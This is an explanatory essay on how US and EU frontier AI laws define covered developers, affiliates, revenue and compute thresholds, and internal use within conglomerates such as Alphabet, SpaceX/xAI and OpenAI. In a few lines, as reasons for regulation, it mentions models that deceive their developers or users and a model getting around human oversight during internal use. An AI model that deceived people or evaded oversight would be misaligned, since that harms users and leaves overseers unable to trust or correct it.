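# Drawing legal boundaries around frontier AI activity inside large technology conglomerates

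## Why is frontier AI hard to separate from the rest of a technology company?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the work of building them. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to write laws for the companies that do this work because they worry that these models could help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems, or could deceive their developers. Few companies build such models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten.

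Some frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do little else. Others belong to conglomerates, groups of companies under one parent that run several different businesses. Alphabet, the owner of Google, also sells advertising and cloud computing, and SpaceX also launches rockets. A law covering "the developer" of a frontier model is therefore harder to apply to Alphabet than to Anthropic, because the developer at Alphabet could be a research group, a subsidiary or the whole company, which had 190,820 employees at the end of 2025 according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K*.

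### Frontier models and training compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can support many different applications. The report's examples of frontier models from March 2025 include Google's Gemini 2.0, Meta's Llama 3.3, xAI's Grok-3, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

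Which models are "most capable" changes whenever someone releases a better one, so legislators need something they can measure. American laws usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. In the legal sense, then, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training exceeded that threshold.

The operations used to train a model are hard to count. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across nearly the whole internet. Post-training then changes how the model behaves, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. When compute thresholds first appeared, the standard view was that pretraining took about 99 percent of the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20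 percent and expected its share to grow. They also list choices that affect the total. Developers now generate much of the data for reinforcement learning with other models, and someone has to decide whether to count those operations. Someone also has to decide whether to count lost work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. Newer models also do better when they have more computing time to work on a question, and the training total doesn't include that time.

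Ball and Ramakrishnan take all this as a reason to replace training compute with a company's yearly spending on AI research as the trigger, meaning the fact that brings a company under a law. Bommasani and colleagues are more forgiving of thresholds, which they call "often imperfect but necessary", provided that lawmakers can revise them. The choice matters a good deal for a conglomerate. Training compute is measured for each model, so a law that uses it still needs a rule for linking the model to a company. A spending trigger applies directly to a company, but someone must then work out which of the company's spending was on AI.

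### Parents, affiliates and control

A parent is a company that controls another company, its subsidiary. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if the same owner controls both. Both definitions depend on control, which usually means the power to choose most of a company's directors or to outvote the other shareholders. Control does not always belong to the largest shareholder.

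OpenAI, for example, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a reorganisation in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with 26 percent of the for-profit, now OpenAI Group PBC. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has to pursue a stated mission as well as profit.) The same deal left Microsoft with roughly 27 percent. Under a rule that defined the parent as the largest named shareholder, Microsoft would be the parent, but the Foundation is, because it alone can appoint every member of the Group's board and replace them at any time.

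It is harder to tell who controls Anthropic. According to the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' share carries any right to profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run the company and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. For most regulatory purposes, who controls Anthropic probably matters less than it would elsewhere, since the company has no search engine or cloud business to separate from its AI work.

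xAI shows how quickly a stand-alone developer can stop being one. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and it builds the Grok models. In March 2025 it acquired X, the social network, and on February 2, 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both deals as transactions between entities under common control. So SpaceX and xAI were already affiliates when neither owned the other, and the merger turned xAI into a subsidiary. Musk remains in charge throughout: SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after its own listing in 2026. A law that reached only the company training Grok would have applied in the same way the day before the merger and the day after. One that counted the whole group would have taken in a satellite internet business either way, provided it looked for common owners as well as for parents.

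The older technology companies built their AI work internally. Alphabet reports Google as two segments (parts of a company whose results appear separately in its accounts): Google Services, which holds Search, YouTube, Android, advertising and devices, and Google Cloud. Everything outside Google goes under Other Bets. Alphabet centralises frontier model development and reports it separately from all of these, among what it calls Alphabet-level activities. Microsoft sells office software and cloud computing, trains its own MAI models and also runs OpenAI's. Amazon trains its Nova models alongside an online shop and a large cloud business, and Meta trains models alongside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which are funded by advertising. Bommasani and colleagues gave only examples, none of them from Amazon or Microsoft. Outsiders often can't tell whether a given model has passed 10^26 operations.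 Ball and Ramakrishnan noted in 2025 that this was not known even for OpenAI's o1 and o3.

### What the AI work shares with everything else

Data centres and chips are the most expensive resources the businesses share. Alphabet uses the same technical infrastructure, including chips that Google designs itself, to run Search and YouTube, serve Google Cloud's customers and do model research. Anthropic buys much of its computing from outside, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments are contracts with a supplier and a price. When Alphabet's researchers use Alphabet's machines, there may be no such contract, and the cost assigned to the AI work depends on the company's own accounting rule.

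Technology companies can also share computing hardware with AI developers outside their corporate group. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that its Maia 200 chip was running both OpenAI's models and its own MAI models, so the same hardware serves an in-house developer and one that Microsoft does not control.

Staff are harder to assign to a single activity than computing hardware is. An engineer who makes Gemini cheaper to run inside Search is doing AI work and advertising work at once, and any split recorded on a timesheet would be a matter of judgment. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* groups the pay of staff who develop its general AI models with the computing they use, outside every segment. This settles where the model developers belong, but it helps less with the many people who adapt the models to products. At OpenAI, the overlap extends to directors.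 Under the October 2025 arrangement, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also to sit on the Group's board, so nearly the same people would be in charge of both legal entities.

Data flows between businesses too, most visibly at SpaceX, which describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI. Grok draws on X posts as people write them, and X shows Grok to people who came to the platform for other reasons. SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users across Grok and X in March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. A legal boundary that includes X therefore gives the AI business almost five times as many users as one that counts only people who used those features.

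The model itself is the hardest part to separate once it runs inside other products. All 15 of Alphabet's products with at least half a billion users use Gemini. It writes the AI Overviews in Search and works inside Gmail and Docs. Google's cloud customers can build their own applications on it, and Google One subscribers get access to its most capable versions. The resulting revenue counts as advertising when it comes through Search, as consumer subscriptions when it comes through Google One, and as cloud revenue when it comes through Workspace. Gemini's development costs sit outside the segments that earn this revenue. This split reflects how the model is used rather than an accounting error, since one model supports several businesses and customers mostly pay for those businesses' products.

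Conglomerates can keep some AI work separate. Alphabet does this with Waymo, its driverless taxi company. Waymo is one of Alphabet's Other Bets, which operate as independent companies, some with their own boards and outside investors. It depends on AI as much as Search does, probably more, but it sells rides, which other Alphabet products such as Gmail don't need. Frontier models are harder to separate because sister businesses use them. A group that has spent years building one model into its businesses will have more trouble removing it than a group that has just bought a developer.

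### Coverage, measurement and isolation

People may want a legal boundary around frontier AI for three reasons, which they tend to confuse with one another. The first is coverage, which means deciding which companies must obey the law. The second is measurement, which means deciding what costs and revenues count as AI. A regulator needs this if the law has a spending threshold or charges a fee on AI income. The third is isolation, which means requiring the group to keep its AI business separate, for instance in a subsidiary that has only limited dealings with its sister companies.

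A legal boundary that counts a company together with all its affiliates works well for coverage, because the group gains nothing by splitting its AI work among subsidiaries to keep each one under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan have this in mind when they say that the target should be corporate entities "or, in some cases, closely related groups of entities". But a boundary this wide is useless for measurement. Knowing that the law covers all of Alphabet does not show how much of its data centre bill is for AI, or help anyone decide what a separate AI company should own.

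Rough measurement can also be enough to determine whether a rule covers the largest groups. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. SpaceX's AI segment had capital expenditure of $12.7 billion in 2025. Capital expenditure differs from research spending, and some of that money may have gone to X, but only an implausible amount of reclassification would bring the AI work below the threshold. For a group that spends close to $1 billion, coverage would depend on which expenses are counted.

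The boundary of SpaceX's AI segment also works for only one purpose. The segment contains the AI computing, Grok and X, which is reasonable for investors who want to know how the business that SpaceX bought is doing. But if the same boundary were used to isolate frontier AI, it would isolate a social network along with the models. The segment also excludes spending that could be counted as AI. SpaceX plans to put AI computing satellites into orbit as early as 2028 and presents Starship, its new rocket, as the way to make that affordable, but the $3.0 billion that it spent on Starship research in 2025 is in the Space segment. It is defensible to count some of that as AI spending or none of it.

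A segment's share of the group can also change quickly. AI's share of SpaceX's revenue rose from about 17 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to about a third in the second, based on second-quarter figures in Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). If a law applied only to groups whose main business was AI, regulators would have to keep checking which groups it covered.

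Isolation needs the narrowest and most practical boundary, because the company has to move staff, contracts and machines across it. Alphabet's accounts already separate model development from its business segments, but an accounting entry has no employees and signs no contracts. If that entry became a company, it would have to sell Gemini back to Search, YouTube and Cloud, and someone would have to set the price. The law's duties would also need to extend beyond the new company. Otherwise, Google could run Gemini inside Search for billions of users without those duties, because it would only be a customer of the covered company.

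The closest precedents come from tax, where officials check the prices that sister companies charge one another, and from accounting, where rules require groups to report the results of their parts. Banking adds the other two tasks, since legislators have had to define which companies count as banks and have required some of them to keep one activity separate. Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare financial products to AI models, because both change fast and can become dangerous overnight through a failure elsewhere in the firm.

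## Which companies do frontier AI laws cover, and how do they count affiliates?

A law that treats a company and its affiliates as one group must also specify which groups it covers. Legislators can base coverage on the model, its uses, or the company that builds it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for basing it on the company. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, and all three combine a test of the model with a test of the company's size.

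### Models, uses and companies as triggers

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, had a model-based trigger and would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics pointed out that ordinary models would pass that threshold as computing got cheaper, so legislators limited the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

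OpenAI released the first version of o1 in the same month, and Ball and Ramakrishnan use it as evidence against compute thresholds. o1 owes much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to working longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used too few operations for SB 1047 to apply. A legislator could avoid this problem by naming the dangerous capability itself, such as a strong tendency to deceive users, but developers would then have a reason not to look for it in their models. Such capabilities would also tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

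Use-based triggers apply when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 and whose framework appeared in bills in at least a dozen states. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to things such as jobs, insurance and education. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

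A use-based law would spare regulators from finding the developer inside a conglomerate, because each business that used the model would have its own duties. However, those duties would apply too late to address some of the risks that worry legislators most. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a bank that uses it later can do little about that.

An entity-based trigger is a fact about the company, such as its size or spending. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that many of the risks come from how a firm behaves and don't depend on any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, none above a compute threshold.

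Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is $1 billion in spending on "covered artificial intelligence research and development," either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. The term means work intended to produce models that learn from large and varied data, can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, and reason at least about as well as a typical person. The wording is only an illustration, and they say legislators could count only spending on computing or combine spending with a compute threshold.

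They also expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models. They are probably right about the companies, but the amounts those companies spend have risen quickly, as SpaceX's capital expenditure on AI shows. A $1 billion floor can still exclude small companies, but it is no longer a good indicator of which companies are at the frontier.

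Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that an entity-based law could miss dangerous models if much smaller developers learned to build them. They also discuss companies that evade such a law by splitting their spending among subsidiaries to stay below its threshold.

### The case for keeping a compute test

Measuring compute has an advantage when a law is applied to conglomerates that Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss. The number of operations in a training run doesn't depend on how a group allocates the cost of its data centres. Engineers with the same training logs and counting rules should agree on that number to within a small margin, whereas accountants could reasonably disagree about whether a group spent $900 million or $1.1 billion on frontier AI.

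The state laws and the federal bill all add the computing used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant modifications to the computing used for the original training run. They do not specify how to count the computing used for synthetic data and failed runs, which matters mainly for models close to the threshold.

Another advantage of a computing threshold is that it can apply before training is finished. A developer has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will use. California's and New York's definitions therefore include a person who has only started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording also covers planned spending, but a revenue test counts only past revenue.

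Compute also separates frontier models from the rest of AI. A retailer could spend $1 billion a year on warehouse robots and demand forecasts without building a general-purpose model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition of covered research excludes that spending, but someone then has to judge whether a project aims at human-level reasoning across many domains.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's o1-mini objection is weaker when a law uses compute to identify the company. A developer needs only one model above 10^26 operations to become a frontier developer, so it is covered even if its smaller models fall below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan say this kind of mixed trigger could be a sensible intermediate step, in a law whose duties would then apply to all of the company's risky activities.

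The existing laws apply to only some of a covered company's models. In New York, for example, a large developer's published safety framework has to cover its "frontier models", so it can leave out a small but capable model below the compute threshold. Legislators could fix this while keeping the compute trigger by extending the duties to the developer's other general-purpose models.

### The American thresholds compared

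California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines two categories of developer, according to the text that Counsel Stack, a legal research service, reproduces. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

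New York amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in 2026 to use the same two definitions. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same thresholds in its engrossed text, the version a chamber prepares for final passage. Illinois has since enacted the law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI.

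The federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that keeps the compute threshold and adds a spending criterion. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and very large developers would need a government-licensed organisation to check whether their safeguards are adequate.

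| Law or bill | Compute | Revenue, with affiliates | AI spending, with affiliates | Period | Affiliates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | No test | Preceding calendar year | Control "directly or indirectly" |
| New York RAISE Act, large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | No test | Preceding calendar year | Control "directly or indirectly" |
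| Illinois SB 315, large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | No test | Preceding calendar year | Control "directly or indirectly" |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months, reassessed monthly | Control "through an intermediary" |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months, reassessed monthly | Control "through an intermediary" |

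The federal amounts are three-year totals. The AI spending threshold averages about $333 million a year for a large developer, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure, and about $3.3 billion a year for a very large one. The revenue threshold for a large developer averages less than $17 million a year, which would exclude almost no developer that could afford to train a frontier model and sell access to it.

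If Congress passed the bill, these thresholds would probably replace the state ones in practice. The bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute this clause targets.

The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, as *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. This protects small developers from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. But it fits badly with the bill's instruction to set thresholds that include developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. If better training methods made a model trained with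 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law.

The bill is still at an early stage, and the thresholds above, which are from July, could change. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a wider discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released earlier in 2026. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and two House committees received it the same day. LegiScan, a legislation tracker, showed no further action by early September. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to the Targeted News Service.

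Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival proposal on the same day as Trahan's update. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a broader safety law. Both proposals have Republican and Democratic sponsors, so the choice between them doesn't simply follow party lines.

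The European Union's AI Act (2024) has no company-size test for frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the Act as an example of use-based regulation, which is true of its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but its rules for general-purpose models are model-based. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider then has to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model doesn't present such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users, and can change the threshold itself. Because coverage doesn't depend on revenue, the Act needs no rule for adding up affiliates to decide which providers are covered.

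### What these tests do to a conglomerate

Alphabet earns $500 million in less than a day, so the state revenue test never excludes it. The same is true of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, whose revenue from software, shopping or advertising has nothing to do with the size of their AI work. For these groups compute alone decides. If none of Microsoft's own MAI models has passed 10^26 operations, Microsoft is not a frontier developer in California, however much it earns from running OpenAI's models. If one of them has, Microsoft is a large frontier developer immediately. (Which company inside the group then has to carry out the duties is a separate matter.)

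New York's regulator must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Conglomerates are already known to meet the revenue condition, so when one appears on the list, readers can infer that it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, which outsiders mostly can't find out today.

The federal bill would also consider a company's spending, which need not be on frontier models. The bill counts money for "artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". It takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute that includes systems making predictions and recommendations. On a plain reading, this covers the software that ranks advertisements or drives Waymo's cars. Deciding what counts as AI spending raises separate accounting problems, but the broad definition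 already changes which companies fall into which tier.

Three hypothetical companies show how much the choice of test matters. Each has trained one general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has had steady revenue and spending for three years.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI development spending | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
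| Retail group | $60 billion | $130 million, all on the model | Large | Frontier developer only | Not covered |
| AI start-up | $100 million | $1.2 billion, all on general-purpose models | Frontier developer only | Large | Covered |
| Advertising group | $150 billion | $4 billion, of which $200 million on the model | Large | Very large | Not covered |

The European presumption would apply to all three companies if they offered their models in Europe. American laws and proposals differ on whether they cover each company.

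If the revenue test exists to spare small companies the cost of compliance, then the state result for the retailer and the advertising group is as intended. A group with $60 billion in revenue can afford to write a safety framework, and its other businesses don't make its model less dangerous. Counting the whole group's revenue also prevents a subsidiary with no customers of its own, as a research laboratory may well be, from presenting itself as a small business.

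The start-up is the more serious problem for the state laws. It spends far more on frontier AI than either of the large groups but escapes the heavier duties because it has few customers so far. AI start-ups often raise billions of dollars before they sell much, so revenue is a poor measure of their size. The federal bill handles this case better because it ties coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments", according to Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, in the press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

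The federal bill does worse with the advertising group. It would put the group in the strictest tier mainly because of AI unrelated to the risks the bill addresses, while the start-up, which spends six times as much on frontier AI, would be a tier below. Ball and Ramakrishnan's narrower definition of research would correct this, but the group would have to separate its $200 million of frontier spending from the other $3.8 billion, and a regulator would have to check the split.

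For now, the state approach seems good enough for conglomerates. Few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those that do can reasonably be asked to publish a framework. The approach will work less well as computing gets cheaper. Once a bank or car manufacturer can pass the threshold with a modest project, the revenue test will put all such companies in the top tier, and the only remedy will be to raise the compute threshold or add a spending test.

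### Who counts as an affiliate

The three state laws define an affiliate in the same words, as a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with another person, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The long-standing definition in federal securities regulations is similar but places the comma differently, so that it reads "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". Someone could argue from the state laws' comma that even direct control must run through an intermediary, but the argument would probably fail because it would leave "directly" with no meaning.

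The state definition covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, however many layers of ownership separate them. It also covers companies linked only by a shared controlling owner, as SpaceX and xAI were before their merger. An affiliate's revenue counts in full, whatever share of the affiliate the group owns.

None of the three laws defines control. Securities regulations define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or some other means, and a court might well adopt that definition. Under such a test, the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group and Microsoft probably does not. This doesn't affect whether OpenAI or Microsoft meets the revenue test, because each would pass it alone. The lack of a definition would matter for a developer with, say, $200 million in revenue and a technology company holding 45 percent of its votes, because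 the developer would be large only if that investor had control.

New York will require a large developer's disclosure statement to list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of the developer if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held. If the parent is publicly traded, the statement lists only those who own at least 50 percent. A founder who controls a publicly traded group through shares with extra votes may therefore not appear on the list.

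New York and Illinois also define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase missing from California's definitions. This could matter for compute because the laws add up affiliates' revenue but apply the compute test to the one person who trained the model. In New York or Illinois, a regulator could argue that two companies that trained a model together were one person, even if neither controlled the other.

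The federal definition is much narrower if read literally, because it omits the word "directly". An affiliate is an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that "through such intermediary" is controlled by the other entity or shares a controller with it. If a parent owns all the shares of an AI developer, there is no intermediary between them, so the parent is not an affiliate. A cloud company that the parent also owns directly is not an affiliate either, because there is no intermediary between the parent and either subsidiary.

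How affiliates are counted could greatly change a developer's duties. Suppose a developer has spent $4 billion on AI over 36 months and earned $30 million from outside customers, while its sister cloud company has spent another $8 billion on AI and the group has earned several hundred billion dollars. If every affiliate counts, the group has spent $12 billion on AI and the developer qualifies as very large. On the literal reading, only the developer's own figures count. Its revenue is below $50 million, so it does not qualify even as large and would have no duty to publish a safety framework.

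Putting a holding company between the parent and the two subsidiaries would reverse this. The parent would count as an affiliate because it would control the developer through an intermediary, and the cloud company would count too. The holding company would not, because it would own the developer directly. Similarly, whether SpaceX and xAI were affiliates before their merger might have depended on whether Musk held his shares personally or through a trust.

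It is hard to believe the sponsors wanted this. Trahan's summary simply describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates", and the bill has other signs of hasty drafting. Its definitions are numbered 1 to 22, but its cross-references point to subsections (l), (o) and (v), which don't exist there. These are the 12th, 15th and 22nd letters of the alphabet, and definitions 12, 15 and 22 are those of a frontier model, a large developer and a very large developer, so an earlier draft presumably used letters. A court that saw the affiliate definition as another drafting error might read direct control into it.

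A company with billions of dollars in compliance costs and penalties at stake would have good reason to argue for the literal text, though. The regulator could not easily settle the question, because the bill lets the Under Secretary make rules on safety frameworks, auditors, reporting procedures and the numerical thresholds but gives no express power to define an affiliate. Copying the state definition into the updated bill would solve the problem.

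## Which company in the group is the developer, and does internal use count?

Under the state laws, a sister company's revenue can put a frontier developer in the top tier, but the sister company takes on no duties of its own.

Which company is the developer hardly matters if one corporation employs the researchers, owns the chips and sells the products. But groups often divide this work among subsidiaries, either for tax or liability reasons or because they bought a company and kept it separate, as SpaceX did with xAI.

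### The person that trained the model

Suppose a parent owns three subsidiaries. The research company employs the people who build the model, the chip company owns the data centres, and the product company sells a search engine and a chatbot that run on the model. California's law, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power. New York uses the same wording.

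The research company best fits the definition of developer. Its staff write the training code, start the run and decide when to stop it, and it uses the computing power even if it rents that power from its sister. Supplying the machines shouldn't make the chip company the developer, because a cloud provider would then be the developer of every frontier model its customers trained, and nothing in the laws suggests that legislators wanted that. If the parent's board approves a run costing billions of dollars and orders the research company to begin, the parent has arguably "initiated the training". Legislators probably chose that phrase to cover a developer whose run is still under way, but the text doesn't rule out the wider reading or limit a model to one developer.

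If only the research company is the developer, it has duties that depend on what its sister companies do. Its safety framework must describe how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are stored on the chip company's servers. The Illinois General Assembly text gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has happened. Read literally, this means that if the product company's staff notice an incident on Monday and tell the research company on Thursday, the 72 hours start on Thursday. A court might treat the sister company's knowledge as the developer's, but the text doesn't require this.

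The product company would probably adapt the model to search. In California and New York, this wouldn't count as training a frontier model, because the person must have used more than 10^26 operations and adapting a model takes far fewer. The Illinois and federal definitions don't tie the computing to the person as clearly. Since the threshold adds fine-tuning to the original run, someone could argue that whoever fine-tunes a frontier model has trained one. A court would probably reject that reading because it would also turn many outside customers into frontier developers.

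Selling the model within the group is a harder case because it could leave the model outside any company's framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed that June, made the buyer the responsible developer if it acquired full intellectual property rights and the seller kept none. The amended law has no such rule. If the research company transfers its model to a sister company that holds the group's intellectual property, the sister is not a developer because it has trained nothing. The research company's framework has to cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", but the company could argue that the transferred model is no longer one of them. The law clearly requires only a new disclosure statement when ownership changes.

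The New York and Illinois laws might solve these problems at once, because under them a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert". If the parent and its three subsidiaries are one person, that person trained the model, owns it and knows what any of its members knows. But both laws add affiliates' revenue to the developer's, which would be unnecessary if the developer already included its affiliates. The phrase therefore more likely covers only companies that train a model together.

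The March 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) directed courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliates jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability and that structure frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages. The clause was gone by June. Its removal matters little at the present level of fines, since the amended law caps penalties for most violations at $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. A group worth hundreds of billions of dollars would not set up an empty subsidiary to avoid fines of that size, and would probably pay them whichever company was fined. The clause would matter much more if legislators raised the penalties.

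### Whether a sister company is a third party

The three state laws and the federal bill define "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model, whether to use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. They exclude access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and a large frontier developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. None of the four texts defines "third party", so it is unclear whether the research company deploys a model by giving it to the product company.

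A contract lawyer would call a separately incorporated sister company a third party, but most managers would use the term only for someone outside the group. The texts contain hints both ways. Illinois and the U.S. House of Representatives bill require a yearly third-party audit and forbid the developer to choose an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. That ban would be partly redundant if "third party" already excluded sister companies, but this is only a weak hint that they are included, because the ban also applies to unrelated firms that own a few shares. A stronger hint that they are excluded comes from the requirement that frameworks describe how developers use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. New York's law has no rule about financial interests, so if sister companies were third parties there, a group could have one subsidiary check another and call it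 outside assessment.

The product company's launch complicates things further, because it is the product company, not the developer, that offers the model to the public.

| Reading of the law | Research company gives the model to the product company | Product company offers it to the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate persons, and a sister is a third party | Deployment, so a transparency report is due | Report already due |
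| Separate persons, and a sister is not a third party | No deployment | The product company is not a developer, so arguably no report is due |
| The whole group is one person | No deployment | Deployment, so a report is due |

Legislators can't have intended companies in the same group to count as separate persons but not as third parties to each other, since a group could then launch a frontier model to millions of people without a transparency report. A court could avoid this result by holding that the research company makes the model available to the public through its sister company, because the definition doesn't require the developer to do so directly. This seems the best reading, and it matches current practice, in which companies publish a report when a model reaches customers.

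It would be better to define "third party" and "control" by rule than through a lawsuit. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt regulations to implement the law, and it could define both terms in a few lines.

### What the internal-use duties add

Internal use means that the company or group that built a model uses it without offering it to outsiders. Developers can keep a model to themselves for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo recounts in the work named below. Some of the most worrying uses are internal, such as having a model write the code for its successor with little human checking.

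The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. It also banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the ban covered internal use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended law on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendment aligned some key definitions with California's. The amendment removed the developer's own use from the definition of deployment and dropped the ban.

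The New York State Legislature text has reporting duties instead. A large developer's framework must cover how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The developer must send the regulator a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. Illinois has nearly identical duties. The federal bill omits "extensively", so developers' frameworks would have to cover any decision to use a frontier model internally.

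These duties have two gaps. No text defines how much use is extensive, and a duty to summarise "any assessment" requires nothing from a developer that hasn't made one. The main protection against the second gap is the developer's own framework. A developer that promises regular assessments in its framework and skips them violates the law by not following it.

Whether a sister company counts as internal also determines who learns about a conglomerate's models. Transparency reports are public, but New York exempts the internal-use summaries from its freedom of information law. For example, a research company could give an unreleased model to its sister's 5,000 advertising engineers. If this counts as deployment, the public gets a report on the model before or at the handover. If it counts as internal use, only the regulator gets a summary, up to three months later. A group that wanted secrecy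 would therefore argue that its sister companies are not third parties, which is the more natural reading of the words.

### Who is the provider in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". A provider develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Unlike the American definitions, which depend on who trains the model, this one depends on who brings it to market.

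In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with several examples of who counts as a model's provider, none of which mentions corporate groups. If one company has another develop a model on its behalf and then places the model on the market, the first company is the provider. In a group, that would be the product company, if the research company works to its instructions. But if an upstream company develops a model and makes it available to a downstream company in the EU, the upstream company is the provider. The downstream company may then be the provider only of the AI system it builds on the model, such as a chatbot. The answer therefore depends on whether the research company built the model for the product company or for itself, which may depend on a contract between two companies that report to the same managers.

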